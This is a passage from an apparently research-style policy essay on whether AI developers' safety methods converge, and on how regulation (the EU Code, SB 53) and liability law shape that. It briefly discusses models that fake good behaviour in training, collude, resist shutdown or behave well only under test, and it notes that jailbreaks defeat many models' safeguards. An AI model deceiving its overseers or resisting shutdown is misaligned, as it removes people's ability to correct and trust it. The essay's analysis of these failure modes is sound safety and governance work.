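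There is better evidence that the Frontier Model Forum spreads definitions. In a technical report on testing, the Forum gives an example of a capability that would be intolerable without safeguards, and it closely follows the wording of Anthropic's threshold for weapons. The report also describes a standard experiment in which novices attempt key steps of a simulated biological attack with or without a model's help, and researchers compare their success rates. If companies adopt this design, their results will be easier to compare, but any weakness in it will affect all of their results.

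### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, and the Code of Practice is a voluntary way to meet them. The European Commission says the Code's safety chapter is relevant only to a small number of providers. The chapter's independent chairs, in a statement hosted by the Future of Life Institute, stressed that it "specifies a way of complying" with the Act, which implies that there are other ways. However, a company that does not follow an approved code has to show the Commission that its alternative is adequate, much like Birch, the hypothetical developer that had to justify leaving out message filters.

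*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires companies that sign it to keep a "state-of-the-art" safety framework and to run tests that are at least state of the art. It defines the term as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. This standard is higher than industry custom, since a company could not meet it by matching the average.

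The effect on methods depends on who decides what counts as the state of the art. Under the Code's introductory principles, a company can advance the state of the art by achieving equal or better safety through different, more efficient means. If regulators instead treated the leading company's technique as the standard, every other company would have to copy it.

Another provision rewards resemblance. The Code lightens some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one whose safety a company has already assessed:

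- The company may not need independent outside evaluators, as the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains. The comparison rests partly on similar benchmark results.
- It may not have to publish summaries of its framework and model reports, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.
- OpenAI also plans to use the provision when it decides whether to update a model's safety report.

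This relief mostly encourages a company to keep its new models similar to its own earlier ones, rather than to copy a competitor's approved model. A company has to know the other model's design and safeguards in detail before it can rely on the comparison, and it will usually know that only about its own earlier models or models with published weights. A developer that replaced its filters with an entirely new safeguard would have more trouble showing that nothing had changed for the worse.

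The timing of changes suggests that the Code has affected companies' procedures. It requires them to consider four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares this requirement with the companies' own lists. Manipulation provides the clearest evidence of the Code's effect. OpenAI tracked persuasion in its first Preparedness Framework in 2023 and dropped it in April 2025. After the Code appeared, OpenAI covered manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published to meet legal requirements, though it calls its approach exploratory. Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own framework in a version dated September 22, 2025, ten weeks after the Code appeared.

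METR (2025) also helped spread the EU's list by publishing a template framework in August 2025, based mainly on the Code, with the same four risks and a section on similarly safe models. The Code may eventually influence companies outside Europe's reach, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that it could shape expectations worldwide.

### California and New York

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer approaches incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices." This provision writes something close to industry custom into a statute, but it requires only a description, so a developer could presumably explain why it rejects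 a practice that others accept.

California's law requires developers to address thresholds, but the passage that METR quotes lets them choose their own. It prescribes no particular technique, such as message filtering. The law should mainly affect documents, and the companies' documents do follow its text closely. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from one incident, the figures California uses. Anthropic released its compliance framework in December 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) described Anthropic as the first major company to explain its plans. The framework covers weapons, cyberattacks, sabotage by AI and loss of control. Its summary does not mention manipulation, which is on the EU's list.

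New York's RAISE Act adds less variety to AI developers' legal requirements than a separate state law might. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that when California acted, New York was still considering its own bill and California's governor was calling his state's law a blueprint for others. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it close to California's. It still differs in some details, such as a shorter deadline for reporting serious incidents.

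OpenAI and Anthropic both kept their voluntary policies alongside their compliance documents. OpenAI (2026) describes its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. In February 2026, two months after publishing its compliance framework, Anthropic rewrote its voluntary policy and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Laws may therefore make companies' compliance documents similar while leaving companies free to change their voluntary policies.

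### Is there any sign of liability?

If lawsuits shaped safety practices, the change should be clearest where people have sued. The chatbot suicide cases are the best test, and several developers now monitor conversations for signs of distress. OpenAI announced parental controls about a week after the Raine family sued it in August 2025. The lawsuit probably hastened the announcement, but it also brought heavy press coverage and political attention, so nobody can say how much of the response came from fear of damages.

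Liability explains the older procedures less well. Developers adopted capability thresholds and tests for biological weapons before anybody had sued a frontier developer over a catastrophe, though their lawyers may have anticipated such claims. Hurwitz and Lu observe that many companies welcome standards as a source of legal certainty, but they have regulators and politicians in mind at least as much as juries. *Catastrophic Liability* cites research in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough governance records can reduce a nuclear operator's legal liability. That would encourage AI developers to keep more records, whatever safety techniques they used.

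Chinese developers are a rough comparison group, because American courts have much less power over them. DeepSeek and Alibaba also train models with feedback on the models' answers, so the technique spread without much threat of American lawsuits. But DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai had published no safety framework by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. Liability could explain that difference, but so could Chinese regulation, which the institute's reviewers thought Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud were relying on instead.

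No public evidence shows a frontier developer choosing one safety technique over another because its lawyers feared a negligence claim. The closest evidence is a passage on how OpenAI will revise its governance framework. Its legal department oversees the process and decides which updates are needed to keep the framework state of the art, considering factors that include new industry best practices. OpenAI's lawyers are therefore watching what competitors do, but they do so to comply with California's law and the EU's code, and the framework leaves the choice of technique largely open.

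The lack of evidence that AI developers reject safeguards because they would be hard to defend in court is weaker proof that this doesn't happen than it would be in an older industry. Companies keep legal advice confidential, and courts generally protect it even when a lawsuit forces companies to hand over other files. Investigators learned the blood banks' reasoning only years later, from internal memos. If one of the current cases against OpenAI reaches discovery, engineers' messages about launch dates, costs and competitors may show whether anyone rejected a safeguard for this reason.

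## When does similarity between developers make failure worse?

Similar safety methods make an accident worse when people need one developer's models to keep working after another's have failed. If a single failure anywhere would be enough to cause a catastrophe, similarity can make the catastrophe less likely. Nobody has shown how far the frontier developers' techniques are converging, but some arithmetic can show how much harm convergence would do.

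"Shared weaknesses" can mean that one company's layers of protection may fail under the same conditions, so stacking them achieves little. It can also mean that different companies' models may fail under the same conditions. Solving one of these problems does not solve the other. If every company adopted the same well-chosen layers, each would be well protected, but anything that got past one company's layers would get past the others' too.

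### Layers inside one company

Dung and Mai explain why overlap between layers matters by comparing one good technique with ten weaker ones. A company that relies on one technique with a 1 per cent chance of failing has a 1 per cent risk of an accident. Suppose it instead stacks ten techniques that each fail 10 per cent of the time, and an accident happens only if all ten fail at once. If the failures are independent, so that one technique failing does not change the chance that another fails, the risk is one in ten billion. If all ten fail under exactly the same conditions, the risk is 10 per cent, ten times the risk of using the single good technique.

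Even a little overlap in how the layers fail removes most of the benefit of having several. Suppose each of ten layers still fails 10 per cent of the time, but there is a 1 per cent chance of a condition that defeats all ten. The risk of an accident is then about 1 per cent, a hundred million times what it would be if the layers failed independently. Adding more layers with the same flaw would not lower it.

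A company could not confirm the one-in-ten-billion figure by testing, because it would need tens of billions of trials to expect even a few accidents. Butler and Finelli, working at NASA on programs on which lives depend, also found limits to testing. They concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently when the programs are extremely reliable.

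Dung and Mai then compare seven techniques for making models behave well. Two are human feedback and its variant, AI feedback. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier pieces for AI systems to solve, then uses the combined result to train a stronger system. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.

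The table lists seven conditions under which techniques might fail and the techniques that Dung and Mai consider vulnerable to each.

| Condition | Vulnerable techniques |
|---|---|
| Good behaviour in training turns into dangerous behaviour in new situations | All except Scientist AI |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
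| Narrow training, for example on insecure computer code, makes a model misbehave much more widely | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| AI systems collude with each other | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Developers will not accept the technique's cost | Scientist AI, iterated amplification |

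Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation share nearly all their weaknesses because all three are additions to the same standard way of training a model. They are also cheap, so commercial pressure will tend to favour the techniques that overlap most. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, since they share only one condition in the table, but in 2025 Dung and Mai knew of no demonstration of debate in a highly capable general model.

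Dung and Mai reasoned about whether each technique could fail under each condition, but did not estimate how often it would. They call the work exploratory. In their summary, they say iterated amplification is not prone to deception or collusion, but in their discussion they say it may be prone to both. They also set aside monitoring and safety tests, so their analysis does not cover the message filters and account monitoring that companies rely on today.

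Some of the seven techniques are also hard to combine. Debate and iterated amplification assume that a model learns its abilities and its good behaviour in the same process, whereas companies now teach most of the abilities first. Scientist AI would need a different kind of training. One company may therefore be unable to use all seven on a single model, but different companies could each build on a different technique.

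### Five companies with the same risk

Suppose five developers each have a 2 per cent chance per year of a serious safety failure. Their failures might be independent, or the developers might be so alike that they always fail together. They might also share a tenth of their risk, with a 0.2 per cent chance each year of an event that makes all five fail, while the rest of each developer's risk is independent.

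| | Independent | A tenth of the risk shared | Identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one company fails | 9.6% | 8.9% | 2% |
| Two or more fail | 0.38% | 0.51% | 2% |
| All five fail | About 3 in a billion | 1 in 500 | 1 in 50 |
| Average number of failures per year | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Similarity between developers makes failures cluster in the same years without changing their average number, so most years have none and a bad year has five.

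Similarity is dangerous when the other companies serve as backup. If someone uses one company's model to attack computer networks, defenders can use a competitor's model to find and fix the vulnerabilities. A hospital whose AI system starts giving dangerous advice can switch to another supplier. Neither is possible if every model has failed in the same way. When CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed millions of machines, organisations that used other security software kept running. The table also shows that sharing only a tenth of the risk makes a failure of all five companies more than 600,000 times as likely as it would be if they were independent.

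Similarity between developers reduces risk when a single failure is enough to cause the harm. Someone who wants instructions for making a pathogen needs only one model to provide them. If five developers' safeguards each have a 2 per cent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 9.6 per cent when the failures are independent and 2 per cent when the safeguards are identical. The same reasoning applies to a model that escapes human control and cannot be stopped afterwards. Using different methods therefore does not protect against some of the worst dangers that safety frameworks address, and might increase them, unless it makes the individual safeguards better.

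### Banks that diversify in the same way

Many accidents fall between these extremes, because each further failure adds harm but the first is not fatal. The effect of similarity then depends on whether harm grows faster than the number of failures. Banking economists have studied this question in detail since the 2007–2009 financial crisis.

Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011) observe in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* that a bank lowers its own chance of failure by spreading its money across different assets. But if many banks spread their money in similar ways, several are more likely to fail at once, and the economic disruption tends to grow disproportionately with the number that fail.

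For example, suppose two investments each independently lose a random share of their value, with every share from nothing to 100 per cent equally likely. A bank fails if it loses more than 80 per cent of its money. If two banks each buy a different investment, each has a 20 per cent chance of failing, and both fail 4 per cent of the time. If each bank instead splits its money equally between the two, each fails only 8 per cent of the time. But the banks now hold the same things and always fail together, so the chance that both fail has doubled to 8 per cent.

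*Inefficient Diversification* (Bimpikis and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2012) presents a simplified model in which each bank benefits from diversifying, because it reduces the danger of a run by the bank's depositors, but diversification may increase the total risk that depositors face. An AI developer that copies the industry's standard safeguards could be in a similar position, since its own models become safer while the industry loses alternative safeguards that might work when the standard ones fail.

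If harm grows with the square of the number of failures, two failures do four times the harm of one, and five do 25 times as much. If a single failure does 1 unit of harm, the expected harm per year from the five AI companies is 0.11 units if they are independent, 0.15 if they share a tenth of their risk, and 0.50 if they are identical. Sharing a tenth of their risk therefore adds only about a third to the expected harm, while being identical more than quadruples it.

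Beale and colleagues suggest that regulators could encourage "a more diverse diversification" among banks. In their model banking systems, banks' exposure to risk and the diversity of their holdings explained most of the expected cost of multiple failures. Nobody can yet calculate either quantity for AI developers. Banks publish accounts and hold assets with market prices, but there are no comparable records for estimating the chance that a jailbreak will work on two companies' models next year. Banks also lend to one another, so one bank's collapse can cause another's, whereas an AI developer's safety failure does not directly break its competitors' models.

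### Trying several methods at once

Variety also helps when nobody knows which method works. Suppose there are five proposed methods for controlling a new kind of model, each with a 30 per cent chance of working. If five companies all use the same method, the chance that any of them has a working method is 30 per cent. If each uses a different method, and the methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 83 per cent. On average, 1.5 companies have a working method in either case, but with variety, companies whose methods fail are much more likely to have a working one to copy.

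The 83 per cent is too optimistic if one obstacle could defeat several methods, as bad generalisation from training might. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that some obstacle defeats all five, and that otherwise each has an independent 60 per cent chance of working. Each method's overall chance is still 30 per cent, but the chance that at least one works falls to about 50 per cent.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, examine this benefit in a more realistic setting. Their article is mainly about employers who all use the same hiring algorithm, but one part applies to any choice between untested options. They simulate 1,000 people who choose in turn between two options with unknown success rates, each picking the option with the better record so far. Under monoculture, everyone sees all earlier results. Under polyculture, people belong to separate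 groups and see a small set of early results shared by all groups, then only their own group's results.

When people share all their information, an unlucky start can make the better option look worse than its rival, so they abandon it and never discover their mistake. Separate groups are unlikely to all be unlucky in the same way. In the simulations, the groups' combined record at the end pointed to the worse option less often when there were more groups. Hedden and Raghavan also prove that over a long enough period, a single group is more likely than separate groups to miss the better option.

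They regard this as perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture, but add that it often matters less in practice. Large online companies deliberately test options that look inferior, and even a few people who choose differently can produce enough information for everyone else.

Frontier developers have weaker protections of this kind. There are about five of them, so there may be none that tries something unusual. A developer that deliberately tried a safeguard that seemed inferior would also have trouble defending that choice in court after an accident. However, the industry learns little from variety if it never sees the results. Companies can find out within days how well different filters stop jailbreaks, but they may not learn which methods would control a far more capable model until they build one.

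Someone also has to keep the alternatives usable. Dung and Mai recommend holding some techniques in reserve in case conditions change, for example if current training methods turn out to make models resist shutdown. If engineers all work with one safety method, they might lose the skill to use others, as obstetric staff lost the skill of listening to fetal heartbeats after monitors replaced it.

### Do separately built systems fail separately?

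Using different teams does not guarantee different weaknesses. Engineers had proposed running several separately written programs side by side and following the majority, on the assumption that the programs would rarely make the same mistake. Aircraft makers and railways were already using the idea when Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

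Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same instructions. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students could not discuss the work with each other. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 tests. They then ran all 27 on a million more tests and checked the answers against another program that they had tested thoroughly.

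Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in less than 1 per cent of tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if the failures had been independent. On two tests, eight programs failed together. About half of the faults the researchers found involved more than one program.

In the preliminary analysis, every common fault appeared at both universities, so the shared mistakes did not come from copying or shared teachers. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but wrong in borderline cases on a computer with limited precision. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. The programmer with the most experience of such systems made several of the same mistakes as the rest. When asked which parts of the task were hardest, the students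 gave surprisingly similar answers.

The programs were short, most of the programmers had little professional experience, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other problems. Supporters of the technique also attacked the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two researchers accused some of them of misdescribing it. Knight and Leveson did not reject the technique altogether in the original article. They recommended more research into how shared faults arise, and noted that hardware designers look for ways all their backups could fail and deliberately change the designs to prevent them. AI companies that work separately without comparing the weaknesses of their methods may be less diverse than they think.

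*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tested hundreds of models on public sets of multiple-choice questions and measured how often two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer. Models agreed more often when they had the same developer or underlying design, and when they were more accurate. One model from Google and one from Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, though the companies have not announced any connection between the models.

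Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that allows for accuracy. Two models that each answer 90 per cent of questions correctly will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions by chance, so raw agreement makes good models look more alike than they are. An older measure, on which theirs builds, corrects for this:

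similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If the two models actually agreed on 91 per cent of questions, their similarity would be 0.09 ÷ 0.18, or 0.5. A similarity of 0 means they agree no more often than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. Goel and colleagues refined the formula to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for each model's confidence. They compared 130 models and found that the mistakes of models from different developers became more similar as the models became more capable.

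Companies can check a model by having another AI system judge its answers, but this works less well when the two make similar mistakes. In the same study, nine AI judges marked the work of 39 models and consistently favoured those whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One Chinese model, Qwen, judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71 per cent of the time and an American competitor, Llama, 67 per cent, although Llama did better on a version of the test with known answers, by 51 per cent to 41. A developer would therefore gain less from using a competitor's model as a check if both models missed the same mistakes. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that AI agents built on similar models within a single organisation can also be vulnerable to the same inputs.

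How similar the models look depends on the comparison, however. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed data from these two lines of research and accounted for the difficulty of each question. Models will get questions that are hard for everybody wrong together, even if they have nothing else in common. With difficulty included, the apparent similarity shrank substantially and in some cases became slightly negative.

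Jo and colleagues then show why that result might also mislead. They had to estimate a question's difficulty from how many models got it wrong, so if all the models share a blind spot, the questions inside it look difficult. When the researchers analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models did not seem correlated, although they probably have a lot in common. The correlation appeared as the researchers added other companies' models. They conclude that monoculture is hardest to measure when it exists, and prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

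The cause of a shared failure hardly matters to someone who needs a backup, as Knight and Leveson point out about their programs. But the cause does affect the remedy. If models fail together because their developers trained them alike, using different methods should help. If they fail together because some attacks are hard for any model to resist, variety will help much less, and developers will need better methods.

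Exam questions are also only a rough guide to safety. Testers have found ways around the safeguards on many companies' models, and the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which Dung and Mai quote, concluded that no current method reliably prevents even overtly unsafe outputs. This evidence shows that weaknesses are common, but not how often a single attack works on several companies' models.

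### Combining every method

Developers who share a method can combine their separate methods instead of all adopting one of them. In Hedden and Raghavan's hiring simulations, employers who each used their own algorithm chose better staff than employers who all used one equally accurate algorithm. But employers did best when they shared an algorithm that averaged everyone's estimates, because every decision then used all the information the separate algorithms had.

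The same can be true of safeguards. Suppose Alder's message filters and Birch's long-term monitoring each fail 2 per cent of the time, independently. If each company uses only its own method, both companies fail 0.04 per cent of the time, and at least one fails almost 4 per cent of the time. If both companies use both methods, a company fails only when both methods fail. The chance that both companies fail is still 0.04 per cent, but the chance that at least one fails drops to the same figure. Making the two companies identical has therefore left nobody worse off.

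Sharing data can work the same way. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study why models trained on the same examples make the same mistakes in *Monoculture Robust Learning*. Some mistakes depend on chance during training, and retraining can avoid them. Others occur because the examples leave something out. Retraining on the same examples does not help with those, and in the worst case only more independent data will.

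Suppose that five developers train their models to resist jailbreaks, and that one jailbreak in a thousand is of a certain unusual type. If all five train on the same list of 1,000 jailbreaks, there is a 37 per cent chance that the list has no example of that type, which leaves all five unprepared. If each collects its own 1,000, each still has a 37 per cent chance of missing the type, but the chance that all five miss it falls to 0.7 per cent. If they pool those five lists, the chance that all five miss it is still 0.7 per cent, and each developer's own chance of missing it falls to the same figure. Pooling is therefore better than keeping the lists separate, even though it makes the developers' training more alike.

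Hedden and Raghavan doubt that combining methods is always practical, because building the combined algorithm may mean repeating everybody's work. In AI safety, some techniques do not work together in one model, and a company with a fixed budget may have to build each safeguard less well. It could then resemble the banks that split their money, with two weak layers that the same moderately skilled attacker can get past. Having different developers use different methods is most valuable where one developer cannot use them all.

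Several of Hedden and Raghavan's other reasons for thinking monoculture is less harmful than its critics suppose do not apply to AI safety. They point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will be unemployed whether employers use one algorithm or many. But the number of safety failures is not fixed, and the same attack could work on every model. They acknowledge that their argument is weaker where there is no such limit, as with film awards, where every jury could choose the same actor.

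They also argue that competition limits monoculture, because an employer with better information can hire good people everyone else has missed. A developer that finds a better safeguard does not get a similar reward. Much of the benefit goes to strangers who never learn that they escaped an accident, and a jury may judge the unusual method more harshly if it fails.

### The case for uniformity

Some companies are more careful than others, as the wide spread in the Future of Life Institute's grades suggests, but the examples so far mostly assume that all are equally careful. Suppose two of the five developers have a 1 per cent risk of failure and the other three have a 4 per cent risk, all independent. The chance that at least one fails is 13.3 per cent. If the other three copied the two safer companies' methods exactly, so that all five failed together or not at all, the chance would drop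 to 1 per cent. For any danger where one company's failure is enough to cause the harm, raising the worst companies to the level of the best reduces the risk far more than variety does.

Copying also raises the chance that all five fail, from about six in a billion to 1 per cent. If the careless companies instead reached the same level of care with independent methods, the chance that all five failed would be only one in ten billion. The chance that at least one failed would be 4.9 per cent, still well below 13.3 per cent. However, companies that neglect safety are unlikely to invent good methods, and copying is the quickest way for them to improve.

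Uniformity also makes companies easier to compare, as crash-test ratings did for cars. Similarly, Hedden and Raghavan argue that discrimination in hiring may be easier to detect and correct if it comes from one algorithm than from many. But comparison mainly requires common tests, and companies with different safeguards can take the same test.

Repairs also spread faster among similar companies. When one developer finds and fixes a weakness, competitors with the same method can apply the same fix, while a competitor with a different method would learn little. Suppose that among the five identical companies with a 2 per cent risk, nine times out of ten the weakness causes a failure at one company first and the others repair it in time. The chance that all five fail drops from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent, and the average number of failures drops from 0.1 per year to 0.028. Independent companies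 would still average 0.1. Identical companies that share warnings quickly could therefore have fewer total failures than different companies that cannot learn from one another.

This advantage depends on the developers telling each other what went wrong and on the first failure being visible and survivable. The blood banks' virus had already infected many people by the time the first transfusion patients fell ill. Jailbreaks usually come to light quickly because people boast about them, but a model that has learned to behave well during tests and badly afterwards might give no warning. If all five developers had used the training method that produced it, they would have nothing trustworthy to check their models with. A developer that had used a different method might be the only one able to discover the problem in the others' models.

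## Could liability law be changed to stop penalising unusual methods?

Courts or legislatures could make an unusual safety method cheaper to defend, and legal scholars have proposed several ways to do it, mostly with doctors and inventors in mind. The earlier worked example gives a rough test of each proposal. In that example, the new method is safer, failing 0.8 per cent of the time against 1 per cent for the common one. But its expected damages are 0.48 against 0.20, because juries find negligence in 60 per cent of its accidents, compared with 20 per cent for the common method.

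### Parchomovsky and Stein's two remedies

Parchomovsky and Stein, who call the present rules a tax on innovators, propose two remedies. The first, "equalizing down," would end custom's privileged status and have courts judge conduct only by its costs and benefits.

A court that weighed costs and benefits perfectly would reverse the result in the example. The two methods cost the same to run, so a developer that kept the riskier one would be found negligent after every accident and would expect to pay 1.00, while a developer with the safer method would pay nothing. Real juries could not be so precise. An expert would need about 35,000 trials of each method to have a four-in-five chance of finding a statistically significant difference between failure rates of 1 and 0.8 per cent. But even a jury that could not tell the methods apart would help the innovator, because the developer with fewer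 accidents would then pay less in damages.

Parchomovsky and Stein concede that custom makes facts easier to establish, protects defendants from jurors' whims and makes verdicts more predictable, but argue that these benefits can never exceed the total value of all tort suits, whereas the value of innovation is virtually limitless. This argument is weak because a benefit with no upper limit can still be small on average. Their introduction does not estimate how many useful inventions the present rules prevent.

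Bexis (2008), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device makers, objects that tort law is supposed to look backward, and that compliance should be a defence where the government dictates an industry's custom. A more practical difficulty is that the residents' lawyer could still cite other developers' message filters as proof that filtering is affordable, even if barred from arguing that Birch was careless because every other developer has them. Jurors might well still conclude that Birch was careless. Prentice and Koehler's participants blamed a stockbroker more for losses on unconventional investments, which suggests that the rules on custom are not the only reason people distrust unusual choices.

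The second remedy, "equalizing up," keeps the custom rules but gives some innovations the same status as customary methods. Bexis explains that special boards of industry experts would choose these innovations. If a board approved the new method and juries treated it like the common one, it would cost 0.16, compared with 0.20 for the common method. Any safer method treated this way would also be cheaper than the common one.

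This remedy keeps the predictability that companies value, but its success depends heavily on who sits on the boards. In an industry with about five frontier developers, many of the people best able to judge a new safeguard work for its inventor's competitors. The blood banks' regulator had a similar problem when it relied on an advisory committee that included the banks' representatives. A board might also want a record of safe use before approving a method, but few developers would use the method until it had approval.

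### Letting custom count only against the defendant

Courts could instead stop defendants from relying on custom while still letting injured people do so. Jurors would hear that a developer had left out a precaution its competitors take, but the developer could not defend itself by showing that it took the same precautions as everyone else.

Medicine has partly made this change. Under section 5 of the new medical Restatement, which Peters endorses, juries no longer have to follow custom. Gibson's theory of feedback also supports the change, because the legal standard drifts less when courts weigh other evidence alongside custom.

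AI developers never had a complete defence based on custom, so for them the change would have to go further than section 5. Suppose juries could not hear the defence, and found negligence in 40 per cent of accidents with the common method instead of 20. That method would then cost 0.40, still less than the 0.48 for the safer one, and the gap would narrow only because the conforming developer paid more. The innovator would still have to explain why it left out what everyone else uses, and its easiest response would be to add the common safeguard to its own. The change would probably raise the level of care and make developers' safeguards overlap more.

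Restricting evidence of industry custom could also hurt innovators. *Getting Evidence of Industry Practice Admitted in Product Liability Litigation* (Brundage, 2020), an article for defence lawyers, describes an "iron law of safety innovation", under which a company that introduces a life-saving feature faces lawsuits for not having introduced it earlier. A manufacturer cannot redesign all its products at once, and a new feature is often expensive at first. The company's natural defence is that nobody else's products had the feature either, which is evidence of custom. AI developers can update a model they host more easily than a manufacturer can update a car, but they cannot add a safeguard to copies of a model whose weights they have published.

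### Two schools of thought

Malpractice law already protects minority methods. Where competent doctors disagree about a treatment, a doctor who follows either school of thought has a complete defence. A concurring judge in *Jones v. Chidester* explained that the defence exists because lay jurors cannot decide which treatment the doctor should have tried.

In *Jones v. Chidester* (1992), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania decided how much professional support a treatment needs to count as a school of thought. John Chidester had operated on Billy Jones's leg in 1979, using a tourniquet to keep the area free of blood, and Jones suffered nerve damage. Experts at trial disagreed about whether the technique was acceptable. The judge told the jurors that the support of a "reputable and respected body" of experts was enough to protect Chidester, and they found in his favour. The Supreme Court ordered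 a new trial because the instruction did not address how many experts were needed. It held that a "small minority" of doctors is not a school of thought. The doctor must show that a "considerable number" of recognised and respected professionals advocate the treatment. They need not be a majority, and the court declined to set a figure.

Other states have required less support for an unusual treatment. Courts in Arizona and Florida have accepted the backing of a "respectable minority" of doctors. *Panacea or Pandora's Box*, a 1993 law journal note on the decision, identifies a third test, based on what a reasonable and prudent doctor would do.

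A safety method that only one AI developer uses would probably fail Pennsylvania's test if its only supporters were that developer's employees. In a 1994 dental case, an oral surgeon relied mainly on an old textbook and a hospital manual to justify injecting alcohol near a nerve. He lost the defence because neither of his experts had ever used the injection for that purpose. The AI developer's engineers would have used their method, but a judge might still count them all as one isolated expert.

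*Gala v. Hamilton*, decided by the same Supreme Court in 1998, suggests a way round this. Two surgeons removed a tumour from a nerve in Hiren Gala's neck under local anaesthesia, and the nerve was damaged. No medical literature discussed which anaesthetic to use for that operation. One defence expert agreed that, as far as he knew, only the defendants had used local anaesthesia for it. But defence experts testified that surgeons often used it for other neck operations, and the court held that expert testimony alone could establish a school of thought.

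The answer depends on how broadly a court describes the method. Similarly, whether tugs customarily carried radios depended on whether a judge counted the captains' own sets. Birch could describe its safeguard as watching accounts for suspicious patterns, which banks do to catch fraud. The residents' lawyer would describe it as operating a powerful model without message filters, which nobody else does.

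The doctrine also covers only some disagreements. *Panacea or Pandora's Box* reports a Pennsylvania case about a small boy who died of pneumonia after a doctor diagnosed a respiratory infection. The court refused to apply the doctrine because the experts disagreed about the diagnosis, not the treatment. By analogy, the doctrine might protect a developer's choice between two safeguards but not its mistaken conclusion that a model had no dangerous capability.

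Expected liability in the example drops from 0.48 to zero for a method that qualifies. Courts that adopted the doctrine for developers would probably also adopt the rest of the professional rule, so the common method would carry no expected liability either, and liability would give a developer no reason to choose the safer method. Choi favours something like this rule for AI, but the doubts about letting competing companies set their own standard apply to it too.

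A method also gets no protection until it has followers, and it needs protection most before then. Evidence from childbirth suggests this matters. The definition of customary care that Healthcare Economist quotes from Mushinski and Zahran already includes the practice of a significant minority of doctors, yet doctors under a national standard were slower to adopt an innovation before it became standard practice.

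### Judging the decision instead of the method

Anna Laakmann proposed in 2015 that courts examine how a doctor decided to depart from customary practice but defer to the choice itself. Jotwell's review calls this a "medical judgment rule," after the business judgment rule that protects company directors who make informed decisions in good faith.

To qualify for protection, a doctor would have to compare the customary treatment with the alternative in light of the general evidence and this patient's needs. The doctor would also have to share all the important information with the patient and agree with them that departing from the customary treatment is justified. Under current law, a patient's informed consent does not protect the doctor from a claim that the treatment itself was negligent. Laakmann rejects letting courts decide for themselves which treatment was reasonable, because they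 usually lack good data on risks and benefits. Geistfeld, the reviewer, questions this because courts make such judgments about products.

Applied to AI, the rule would reverse the comparison. A developer that followed the right process would expect to pay nothing for an accident with the new method, compared with 0.20 with the common one. But the developer would also pay nothing if the new method failed 2 per cent of the time, twice as often as the common one, as long as it had chosen the method carefully and in good faith.

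Laakmann relies on the patient to prevent this, because a patient who understands the risk can refuse. A hospital or bank that buys access to a model could play a similar role, but people whose homes flood after an attack on a water company have not consented to the risk. Without consent, judges can examine only the developer's process, and Edelman's research on employers shows how readily they can accept a procedure as proof that it works. An independent reviewer with the power to reject a method might partly substitute for the patient.

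Courts may also find it hard to adopt Laakmann's proposal on their own. Geistfeld notes that it might require some combination of new statutes, panels to screen claims, and self-regulation by health systems.

### Strict liability for dangerous AI

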